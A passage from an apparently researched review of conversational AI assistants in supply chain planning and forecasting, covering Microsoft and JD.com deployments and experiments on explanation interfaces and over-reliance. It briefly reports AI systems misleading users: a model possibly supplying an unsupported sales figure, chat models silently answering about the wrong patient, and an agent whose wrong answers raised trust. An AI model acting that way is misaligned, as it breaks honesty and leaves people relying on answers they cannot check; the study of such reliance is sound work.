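The published benefits of Microsoft's assistant concern speed. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that planners now get answers in a few minutes instead of days, and estimate that the system has saved them about 23% of the time they spend investigating fulfilment decisions. They don't explain how they made the estimate. The saving may look small next to the drop from days to minutes because planners spent much of the old delay waiting for engineers and could do other work in the meantime. The assistant also covers only the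 most common what-if questions.

The most striking time saving reported, from about a week to minutes, comes from a separate tool, not the question-answering assistant. Each month, planners compare the new plan for server demand with the previous one and explain the changes to executives. The separate tool automates this comparison and emails planners a report of what changed, who changed it and why, along with possible errors to review. If demand in a region fell, for example, the report might give the reason as a new generation of hardware that needs fewer servers. Planners read the report rather than asking questions, so the time saved is evidence for automated reporting but little evidence for the value of conversation.

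People who helped build the system wrote both publications, and they published no measure of decision quality or over-reliance. Planners praised the assistant, but their comments in the chapter are about saving time and working more independently. One planner recalled filing several tickets with the engineering team to find the cause or cost of a problem.

Those tickets were slow, but an engineer read each question and might have asked what "fifteen days earlier" meant or noticed that a constraint was reversed. The assistant removes both the delay and that check. Whether decisions improved overall depends on how often engineers caught such mistakes, how often they made their own, and how many useful questions planners never asked because an answer took too long.

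Microsoft could investigate this without interrupting the planners' work. Engineers could translate a random sample of past questions into constraints by hand and compare them with the assistant's. They could then check how often planners acted on the wrong answers and dismissed the right ones. To calculate RAIR and RSR, they would also need a record of what each planner intended to do before asking.

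Planners are unlikely to discover all the errors through ordinary experience, because many what-if answers are never tested. If the assistant wrongly tells a planner that an alternative is too expensive, she drops it, and the company doesn't find out what it would have cost. Cohen and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors can often learn whether an AI tool was right only if the patient has a follow-up such as a biopsy.

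### JD.com's replenishment assistant

The Chinese online retailer JD.com gives a language model more of the work. In *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant that drafts sales and replenishment plans. When a user asks for the computer department's November sales plan, the software looks up the department's written procedure, and the language model turns it into a list of tasks. For each task, the model writes database queries and code to analyse the results, then revises the remaining tasks based on what it finds. It can also call forecasting functions the company already uses. After finishing the tasks, it writes the plan. Once the plan is in effect, another component compares it with daily sales and suggests corrections.

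In the published example, the assistant recommends a sales target of about 120 million yuan, 15% more than in the previous period, and a 150% increase in the promotion budget to reach it. The example's database query retrieves two years of monthly sales, page views and user numbers, none of which shows how sales respond to a bigger promotion budget. The 15% could come from an analysis that the example leaves out, or the language model could have supplied a plausible figure. A planner who reads only the finished plan can't tell which, whereas OptiGuide's cost figures always come from a solver.

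JD.com's results are closer to a measure of decision quality than anything Microsoft has published about its assistant. Planners spent about 40% less time each week processing and analysing data. The share of plans with a deviation below 5% rose by 22%, and the stock fulfilment rate, which measures how reliably products are available, rose by about 2–3% relative to its previous level. It isn't clear whether the 22% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. If half the plans had been that accurate before, the new share would be 61% in the first case and 72% in the second.

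Qi and colleagues describe no control group, so a calmer season or better forecasts could account for some of the improvement. They also don't report how often planners changed the assistant's plans, so the results don't show whether planners were catching its mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues report that JD.com also uses AI to explain its demand forecasts to managers, and that this increased adoption and trust, but they give no figures.

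### Later deployments

Microsoft has since added many more tools, which it calls agents because they can plan steps, use other software and take actions. Microsoft's *Supply Chain 2.0* reports more than 25 agents and applications in the company's own supply chains, which together save hundreds of hours a month. *AI-Driven Supply Chain* (Bitiukov, 2026), a presentation by a director in the cloud supply chain team, reports more than 70, including tools for optimizing fulfilment and explaining forecasts. It also describes a progression from agents that automate a single task to systems that run entire processes autonomously. Neither source gives figures for the quality of the resulting decisions.

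Microsoft's *Agentic AI is reshaping retail economics* (2026) reports that planners at retail and consumer-goods customers each save 6–12 hours a month on routine work such as collecting data and preparing reports. One unnamed retailer cut its planning staff from 50–60 people to 40–50 "while maintaining performance", as AI took over decisions about how much of each product to send to each store. This account comes from a company that sells the technology. Because the AI now makes those decisions instead of advising planners, it should be judged by comparing the resulting stock shortages and surpluses with those the planners' own decisions would have produced.

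## Loan and bike-rental experiments comparing conversation with fixed explanations

The published accounts of Microsoft's assistant include no group of planners who worked on the same cases from a fixed report, so they can't show what the conversation itself contributes. Several research teams have made that comparison in experiments that gave people a conversational assistant, a dashboard or a written guide to the same predictive model. Their participants were mostly health workers, students and online workers rather than supply chain planners. Conversation did well in tests of whether people could find things out about a model, but its advantage mostly disappeared in tests of whether they made better decisions.

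### Finding facts about a model

TalkToModel is an early system for questioning a predictive model in ordinary language. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 higher. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53% to 70%. As in OptiGuide, a language model translates the question into commands and other software computes the result. Unlike in OptiGuide, that software also writes the answer, using sentences the developers prepared in advance, so the language model can't make up a reason for a prediction.

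The translation can still go wrong. The best version of the language model translated 77% of a set of test questions about diabetes exactly.

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel against a popular open-source dashboard. Forty-five health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training were each asked ten questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. With TalkToModel, the health workers answered 86% of the questions, and 92% of those answers were right. With the dashboard, they answered 75%, and 66% of those answers were right. They therefore got about 79% of all questions right with TalkToModel and about 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

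Most health workers (73%) said they would be more likely to use the conversational tool in future. Only 54% of the trained group said the same, even though every answer they gave using the tool was correct. One of them wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with health backgrounds a chat assistant and a dashboard that used identical explanation methods for a heart disease model. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about which factors mattered most for a single prediction. To answer these, users had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the factors. When asked what had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With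 the dashboard, all five named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the two rankings were side by side on the screen. A planner could similarly mistake a chart of what usually drives demand for an explanation of this month's forecast.

Five people are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are. The chat also confused one participant, who described the language model behind it when asked to describe the predictive model. Barbu and colleagues also tested several language models for the assistant. When a question didn't specify a patient, two of the models sometimes answered about the first patient in the records without saying so. Similarly, a planner who forgot to name a part might get an accurate explanation of another part's forecast. Their assistant displays the command it runs next to the result, so she could notice the mistake. All three participants they interviewed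 wanted a single tool that combined the chat with the dashboard.

The questions in both studies had answers that software could compute. Participants didn't have to decide whether a prediction was right, so a health worker could have answered every question correctly and still accepted every wrong diagnosis.

### Talking through an explanation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, came closer to testing a decision. They asked 60 participants from fields such as business, psychology and chemistry to choose the best of three image classifiers. All three gave the same label to each of five pictures, so participants could compare only the explanations, which highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced each classifier. A classifier that recognises a bird by its beak and feathers, for instance, is more likely to label new pictures correctly than one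 that relies on the branch.

After taking the test once, a third of the participants discussed the explanations with an agent that the researchers had trained for such conversations. Another third talked to the general-purpose model underlying that agent, and the rest reread the explanations for 15 minutes, about as long as the average conversation. Everyone then retook the test. The table shows results averaged over the study's four explanation methods. Participants rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 7.

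| Group | Correct choices, before and after | Felt understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanations | 45% → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| Talked to the general-purpose model | 46% → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| Talked to the trained agent | 46% → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 | 4.1 → 5.0 |

Rereading barely helped, so the gains came from the conversation rather than the extra time. But people's sense of understanding was a poor measure of how much they had learned. The general-purpose model produced about 60% of the trained agent's gain in felt understanding, but less than 40% of its gain in correct choices. Both made mistakes. About one in six of the trained agent's sampled answers was factually wrong, yet its users' trust rose the most.

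Each combination of explanation method and activity had only five participants. Zhang and colleagues also chose pictures for which the more accurate classifier had the more sensible explanation, so anyone who read the explanations properly would choose well. This was reasonable for testing whether people understood the explanations, but a planner can't assume that the more accurate model will have the more sensible explanation.

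### Ten loan applications and three bad recommendations

He et al. tested whether people could tell when to reject an AI's advice. The 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using 11 facts such as income, loan amount and credit history. They made each decision before and after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right on seven and wrong on three, including two where it was highly confident. In a pilot without AI, 20 people were right about 60% of the time.

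One group saw only the recommendation. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the most influential facts, the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation, and a what-if tool. A third got the same explanations through a scripted conversation, choosing questions from buttons and menus. A fourth had the same scripted conversation, but with added prompts to check the facts behind their own first decision. The fifth could type any question to a GPT-4 agent, which selected and reworded the explanations.

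| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement with the AI | RAIR | RSR | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted conversation | 67% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Scripted, with prompts about own reasons | 64% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 63% | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than the 70% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. The clearest effect was on RSR, the share of correct first decisions that people kept when the AI was wrong. It fell from 0.57 with the recommendation alone to 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language-model agent. RSR was significantly lower with every interface than with the recommendation alone, and significantly lower with the agent than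 with the dashboard. There was weaker evidence that explanations helped people accept good advice, as measured by RAIR. Only the scripted conversation had a significantly higher RAIR than the recommendation alone, and the overall test for RAIR did not meet the strict threshold He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses.

Because everyone judged the same ten applications, the accuracy and agreement figures also reveal how much good and bad advice each group followed. Let $a$ be the average number of right recommendations that a participant followed, out of seven, and $b$ the number of wrong ones, out of three. For the agent group,

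$$a + b = 8.9 \quad\text{and}\quad a + (3 - b) = 6.3,$$

so $a = 6.1$ and $b = 2.8$. The same calculation gives 5.3 and 2.1 for people who saw only the recommendation. The agent therefore led people to follow 0.8 more good recommendations and 0.7 more bad ones. They spent an extra 40 minutes on the task and made 0.1 more correct decisions. With the scripted conversation the figures were 6.3 and 2.6, a somewhat better exchange.

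In their abstract, He and colleagues state that conversation can lead to better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. Their tests don't support this well. Self-reported understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted conversations. On one of three trust scales, people with any of these interfaces scored higher than people with none, but those who used conversation did not score significantly higher than those who used the dashboard.

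Objectively measured understanding was significantly lower with the language-model agent than with any other interface. The measure compared the three facts participants named as most important to their decisions with those that had most influenced the AI. It can't fully separate understanding from agreement, because someone who understood the AI's reasons but rejected them would also score badly.

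The agent results need some caution because He and colleagues added that condition as a follow-up. It wasn't in their preregistration, the plan of hypotheses and tests researchers file before collecting data, and its 61 participants weren't part of the original sample. Differences between the two groups of participants could explain part of the gap. Each person also had at most three chances to reject bad advice, and fewer if they had already made the same mistakes as the AI, so individual RSR scores are very imprecise.

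An apparent replication doesn't resolve these doubts, because it can't count as separate evidence. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 people who checked security alerts for drones also had the lowest RSR with a conversational interface. But for the three conditions the papers share, all the reliance figures, including standard deviations and test statistics, are identical to those in the loan study, apart from two accuracy averages. Independent data from another task and a much smaller sample would be very unlikely to match to two decimal places.

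### The illusion of explanatory depth

According to He and colleagues, the over-reliance comes from an illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people think they know how things like bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail. Chromik and colleagues later found that people who read explanations of an AI model similarly felt they understood it, but did poorly when asked to predict its decisions in new cases. By that standard, a planner understands a forecasting engine if she can predict roughly how a price cut will change its forecast, not merely if its explanation of last month's forecast made sense to her.

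A conversation could strengthen the illusion because each answer addresses the question the person just asked, and a language model can turn separate charts into a coherent story. Participants in the agent group sent 1,946 messages, about three per application. Many used the suggested questions, but some asked the agent whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. An answer based on the same AI's explanations might sound like a second opinion, but it would repeat the AI's mistakes.

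Some of the loan results fit this account. Participants who rated the explanations as more useful, or who felt they understood the influential facts better, tended to keep their own answer less often when the AI was wrong, with correlations of about −0.3. The agent group scored lowest on both objective understanding and RSR.

Other results fit less well. If an inflated sense of understanding made people give in, the agent group should have reported the most trust, but its ratings were slightly, though not significantly, lower than those of the other groups with explanations. The agent group's confidence also rose over the first few applications and then fell, so some participants may have started to notice a problem. People whose reasons matched the AI's more closely were more accurate overall but held firm less often, so knowing which facts an AI relies on evidently doesn't tell people when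 it is wrong.

Fatigue is another possible explanation. He and colleagues paid £4 for a task they expected to take 30 minutes, plus five pence for each correct decision. People who had spent an hour on it had little reason to keep arguing. Researchers could test the illusion more directly by asking participants to predict the AI's decisions on new applications, then comparing their scores with how well they expected to do.

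People can feel that they understand more without having a conversation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts with and without a text written by a language model. Participants couldn't ask questions, but the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gain was largest for people with the least experience of such charts. They may have needed the most help, but they may also be the least able to notice a mistake in the text. The study measured only perceptions, so it can't show how much people's understanding actually improved.

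### How often the AI has to be right

An interface that makes people accept more advice could still be worthwhile if the advice were good enough. The loan results give a rough idea of how good. Consider only the decisions on which the person and the AI initially disagree, and let $q$ be the share of these in which the AI is right. Then

$$\text{accuracy on disagreements} = q \times \text{RAIR} + (1-q) \times \text{RSR}.$$

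Compared with the recommendation alone, the language-model agent raised RAIR by 0.13, from 0.35 to 0.48, and lowered RSR by 0.46, from 0.57 to 0.11. The gain equals the loss when

$$0.13\,q = 0.46\,(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{0.46}{0.59} \approx 0.78.$$

The agent would therefore improve decisions only if the AI were right in more than about 78% of disagreements. The break-even point is about 65% for the dashboard and 58% for the scripted conversation. The agent never does better than the dashboard, however accurate the AI is, because its RAIR and RSR are both lower.

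These figures are an illustration based on group averages, not a rule for choosing an interface. Participants disagreed with the AI on different numbers of cases, so the averages don't combine exactly. For example, in the group prompted about their own reasons, accuracy on disagreements was 55%, higher than both the RAIR of 0.52 and the RSR of 0.26, which couldn't happen if all participants' cases were pooled. People might also treat a better AI differently, which would change both ratios.

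The value of $q$ can be much lower than the AI's overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions and a planner on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. Only the AI is right in 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% of cases, and only the planner is right in 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%. The AI is therefore right in 13.5 of every 22 disagreements, so $q$ is 0.61, which is below the break-even point for the agent and the dashboard. If the planner were as accurate as the AI, $q$ would be 0.5.

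The planners at the European retailer changed 5% of their machine-learning forecasts and improved about half of those they changed, so the system was right in about half of the disagreements they acted on. At $q = 0.5$, the loan ratios give an accuracy of 46% with the recommendation alone and 30% with the agent. Experienced planners may keep to their own judgement more often than online workers, but the calculation shows why an expert has more to lose from an assistant that talks her out of it.

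It also shows that breaking even is a weak result. At $q = 0.78$, people would be right in about 40% of disagreements with or without the agent, but in 78% if they accepted every recommendation. A company with a system this accurate might do better to automate routine decisions than to explain them.

A very accurate AI also makes explanations hard to compare. Palod and colleagues point out that when the AI is nearly always right, people who trust every answer do well, and all kinds of explanation seem to work. A company that tested an assistant only in ordinary months, when the forecasts were good, could easily miss a fall in RSR as large as the one in the loan study.

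### Correcting a flawed bike-rental model

People made better use of a flawed model when they could see its errors. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot in which 42 people predicted how many bikes a rental service would hire out in a given hour. They could see a model's prediction and charts of how factors such as temperature, wind and time of day affected it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so some of the charts were implausible. One showed higher demand in strong wind, which a participant could recognise as wrong without knowing anything about machine learning.

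Half the participants could question a language model about the charts, and the others had a set of written questions and answers. Both groups practised on 16 cases, eight of which the prediction model handled well and eight badly. After each case, they saw how far their prediction and the model's were from the true number. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or help, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

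| | Conversation | Written guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in bikes | 101 | 98 | 121 (model alone) |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Overall, the participants had an average error of 99 and clearly beat the model. None of the differences between conversation and written guidance was significant. Kruschel and colleagues think a larger sample would probably not change this, though 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from either. Participants made only modest use of the help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how well conversation works for people who make full use of it.

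The pilot doesn't show why people beat the model, because it had no group without help or without feedback. People may have learned from the feedback, spotted the odd charts, or known that fewer people cycle in bad weather. The researchers had also warned them that the model was imperfect. The model was easy to beat. Training it on all the data would have reduced its typical error from about 130 to about 80, and people might not have improved on that version.

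Still, the contrast with the loan experiment suggests that feedback and visible errors may matter more than the explanation's format. The loan participants went from one application to the next without learning whether the AI had been right. When it recommended rejecting a good applicant, they could compare its explanation only with their own first impression. The bike participants had already seen the model fail in about half of the practice cases, and could compare its charts with what they knew about cycling. The two tasks differed in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis. Kruschel and colleagues plan to test it by varying the charts, the help and the feedback separately.

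People can also catch errors without feedback if the explanation gives them something to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested this with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Fixed explanations written by a language model raised agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of questions people answered correctly from 27.5% to 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. By these figures the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone, which no group in the loan study did.

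This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. With a loan recommendation, being told that the AI gave a lot of weight to credit history doesn't help anyone find out whether the applicant will repay. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used were also too hard for most participants to check, and there the arguments made people accept more wrong answers.

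A planner asks both kinds of question. If the assistant tells her that the forecast already includes a discount, she can check the promotions calendar, but she may have no quick way to check a claim that demand is rising because cars are getting older. Sales figures eventually give her some feedback, but by then she may have forgotten what the assistant told her. The assistant could show its earlier explanations for the same part next to actual sales, although none of these experiments tested that.

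## Forecasters who could consult a language model

In the loan and bike-rental experiments, people asked about a prediction that a separate model had made. A planner can also ask a language model to make the prediction, such as what a supplier's currency will be worth in December. No forecasting engine or solver computes that answer, so its quality depends on how well the language model forecasts.

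Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *AI-augmented predictions* that consulting a language model assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to forecast badly.

### Three assistants and six questions

In November 2023, each of 991 online participants predicted six numbers for December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month and how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on 31 December. All of them had a chat window that looked like ChatGPT and had to use it at least once.

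One group got GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The model was to start from base rates, meaning what usually happened in similar past cases, then adjust for current circumstances and state its uncertainty. A second group got the same model with instructions to ignore base rates, take an extreme view, admit no uncertainty and present itself as objective. The control group got DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions not to forecast.

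The accuracy score measures error, so lower is better. Schoenegger and colleagues took the absolute difference between each forecast and the true value, then divided it by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. This makes errors on flights and exchange rates comparable. If the control group's errors had a standard deviation of 40,000 flights, a forecast that missed by 10,000 would score 0.25. The researchers had planned to trim extreme errors only in the control group, but trimmed them in every group because a few wild answers were distorting the averages.

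The table shows each group's average score, and how far off the two stronger assistants were when the researchers asked them the questions directly.

| Question | Control group | Superforecasting group | Biased group | Superforecasting assistant's own error | Biased assistant's own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
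| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Dollar in roubles | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

People with the superforecasting assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the biased assistant had 28% less. The difference between the two assistant groups was not significant.

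The bitcoin question had a large effect on this result. It asked for the hash rate, which measures the bitcoin network's computing power, but some participants seem to have entered the price of a bitcoin, a far smaller number. People with the biased assistant were at most half as likely to give an answer that could have been a price. Helping someone avoid this mix-up is useful, but it has little to do with forecasting well. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues ran that analysis only after seeing the data, so the difference between the assistants is less certain than the finding that both beat the control.

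### Why bad advice could help

The biased assistant probably helped because many people had no idea how large the right number was. Suppose the true number of flights is 100,000, and one person would have guessed 5,000 and another 2 million. If both instead copy an assistant that confidently answers 146,000, each is wrong by 46,000, rather than by 95,000 and 1.9 million.

Participants' real guesses may have been even more extreme. The biased group scored 0.03 on the flights question. If all its members had copied the assistant's forecast, which was 46% too high, the control group's errors would have had a standard deviation of about 15 times the true number. Schoenegger and colleagues also found that most of the biased group's advantage came from fewer extreme errors.

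Bad advice stops helping when people's own estimates are better than the assistant's. The dollar's price in roubles is easy to look up, and on that question the biased group did worse than the control group. The biased group also did worse when scores were compared by median, which a few wild guesses barely affect. Without the bitcoin question, median scores averaged 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for the superforecasting group and 0.28 for the biased group. The biased assistant apparently helped the people who were furthest off but misled the typical participant. A planner whose statistical forecast is usually within 10% of actual sales has much more to lose from such an assistant than someone guessing blindly.

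### Advice and conversation arrived together

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking with the model, and the deliberation this encouraged, may have been a main reason for the gains. Their experiment can't confirm this. The control group could chat too, but with a weaker model that gave no numbers and didn't discuss forecasts. Any of these differences could explain the result. Participants who asked one question and copied the answer would also have improved the assistant's results as much as those who reached the same number after a long discussion. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

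To separate the effect of advice from that of conversation, researchers could give one group GPT-4 Turbo's forecast as a bare number, give a second group the same number with a fixed written argument, and let a third group question the model about the forecast. Comparing the first group with people working alone would show the effect of the advice, and comparing the third group with the second would show the effect of the conversation. Participants would also need to record a forecast before seeing any advice.

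### Weaker forecasters, harder questions and shared errors

Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to help weaker forecasters most, as studies of other kinds of work had found. They split participants into a more skilled and a less skilled half, based on their answers to three short probability questions and their guesses about how others would answer. The assistants helped both halves about equally. But this measure of skill was so crude that the more skilled half didn't forecast significantly better even in the control group, so the result is weak evidence that skill doesn't affect how much the assistants help.

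The difficulty of the question made no significant difference either. Participants had rated the bitcoin and migrant questions as the hardest of the six. With the bitcoin question excluded, the biased assistant helped significantly less on the migrant question than on the easier ones. However, its forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true number, so the quality of the advice may have mattered more than the difficulty of the question.

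A company that averages several planners' forecasts has a further concern, because an assistant might push them all in the same direction. Suppose $n$ planners have errors that average zero, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two planners' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average forecast then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If ten planners have independent errors of 20 units, the typical error of their average is 6.3 units, because many of the errors cancel out. If an assistant reduces each planner's error to 15 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.6, the typical error of the average rises to 12, even though every planner has become more accurate.

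*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but harmed the collective result. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent harm of this kind. The biased group had the best median scores across all six questions, but the worst when the bitcoin question was excluded. Language models also benefit from diversity. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, but identical models did not.

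### Sales forecasts during promotions

*Humans vs. large language models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2025) used a task closer to a planner's work. In August 2023, 123 business graduate students who had taken a forecasting course predicted sales of 24 health and breakfast products from an Australian food manufacturer. They saw past sales, a statistical forecast, whether a promotion was planned, and whether competitors' activity would raise or lower sales. The researchers gave five language models the same information.

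After adjustment for sales volume, GPT-4's error was within one percentage point of the students'. GPT-3.5's was about 15 points higher and Llama 2's about 9. Promotions added about 3 points to the students' and GPT-4's errors, but about 30 points to GPT-3.5's. These estimates are rough because each model made at most 24 forecasts. GPT-4's error could have been anywhere from 4 points lower than the students' to 6 points higher.

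For certain products, some students saw a statistical forecast that already included the effect of the promotion, but on average this didn't make them more accurate. Abolghasemi and colleagues report that when competitors' activity favoured sales, the students' error was nearly 5 points higher with this forecast than with a simpler one that ignored promotions. The students may have counted the promotion twice, like the planners at the European retailer. When competitors' activity was unfavourable, their error was more than 5 points lower with the forecast that included the promotion. The products in these conditions may also have differed in how hard they were to predict.

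The students and the models worked separately, so the experiment can't show whether students would have done better with a model's help.

### How well language models forecast now

Both experiments used models from 2023, which are far behind current ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the AI systems couldn't copy them. The AI team was ahead on questions with numerical answers, which most resemble demand forecasts, but there were only 21 such questions.

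The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about real events. On the test's scale, which Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50 and a perfect one scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61.

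The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so this comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to the claim of parity for this reason in *Not So Fast*. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a system can do well on questions from prediction markets by copying the market's probability. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions.

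The best systems search for news and combine several models, so a planner who types a question into a general chatbot may get a weaker forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind. These tests mostly cover public events, not one company's sales. When language models checked sales forecasts in *The Forecast Critic* (2025), they had the most trouble noticing when a forecast omitted the spike expected from a coming promotion, even when past promotions had clearly raised sales.

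### People forecasting with newer models

A stronger assistant doesn't automatically make its users as accurate as it is. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot that used questions from the betting market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants worked in teams of three, some with one of four language models, and each entered their own probabilities. Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

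The 35 people without AI scored 14.7, while the models alone averaged 5.5. Ming's figures imply an average of about 13.6 for the 42 people with a model, so access to a much better forecaster improved their scores only slightly.

Scores around that average varied widely with how people used the model. The 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answers scored 10.4. Nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than answering 50% every time. Another nine, who reasoned back and forth with it, scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5.

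This is only weak evidence that genuine dialogue improves forecasts. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards. The nine most accurate were also more curious and intellectually humble, and those traits went with better forecasts among people without AI too. Participants worked in teams, so the nine may have had as few as three independent conversations. The label for the largest group is also doubtful, because people who had copied the models should have scored much closer to 5.5.

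Ming also gave 30 other people a weak model retuned to ask questions and withhold answers, which comes close to testing conversation without advice. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. For them, at least, the model's answer seems to have mattered more than the conversation. Users rated this assistant only 1 to 2 out of 10.

### What a person can add to a better forecaster

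Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where adding a person to a computer made a key difference for about a decade, until computers became much stronger than people. A less accurate person can still improve a forecast if her errors differ enough from the assistant's. Let $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_p$ be the typical errors of the assistant and the planner, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. If neither is consistently too high or too low, giving some weight to the planner's forecast improves on the assistant alone only when

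$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_p}.$$

If the assistant's typical error is 10 units and the planner's is 20, including the planner's forecast in a weighted average can improve on the assistant's forecast only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. With no correlation, the best combination gives the planner's forecast a weight of one-fifth and reduces the error from 10 to 8.9. Weighting the two forecasts equally would increase the error from 10 to 11.2.

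A planner and an assistant that use the same information will make highly correlated errors. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) describes an MIT study which found that even a very capable assistant doesn't help people who don't realise it is telling them something they already know. This misunderstanding can even make their decisions worse. For example, a planner who expects a shortage because of a news report might wrongly take an assistant's agreement as independent confirmation when the assistant has retrieved the same report.

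A planner can add more when she knows something the assistant doesn't, such as a cancelled order, but she may not need to change the forecast herself. *TimeHF 2.0* (2026) describes a retail forecasting system in which users explain in ordinary language when a promotion will start, peak and tail off, and the software estimates the effect on sales. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) goes further by having a language model make the kind of revisions that planners usually make, with evidence for each.

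AI systems are less proven on what-if questions. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still considered them worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a planner about cause and effect. If a company usually discounts products that are selling badly, a forecast of low sales in a discount week may be correct, but it doesn't mean the discount lowers sales.

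A company with a more accurate forecast still has to decide what to do with it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* describes a case in which AI support improved forecasts and reduced product waste but also lowered total sales. Someone had to decide how much waste to accept to avoid losing a sale. Harford argues that the process of forecasting is also valuable because it makes experts and decision-makers think through what might happen. A planner who only reads the assistant's answer misses that practice and may find it harder to recognise a bad forecast later.

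## Consultants who challenged GPT-4's recommendation

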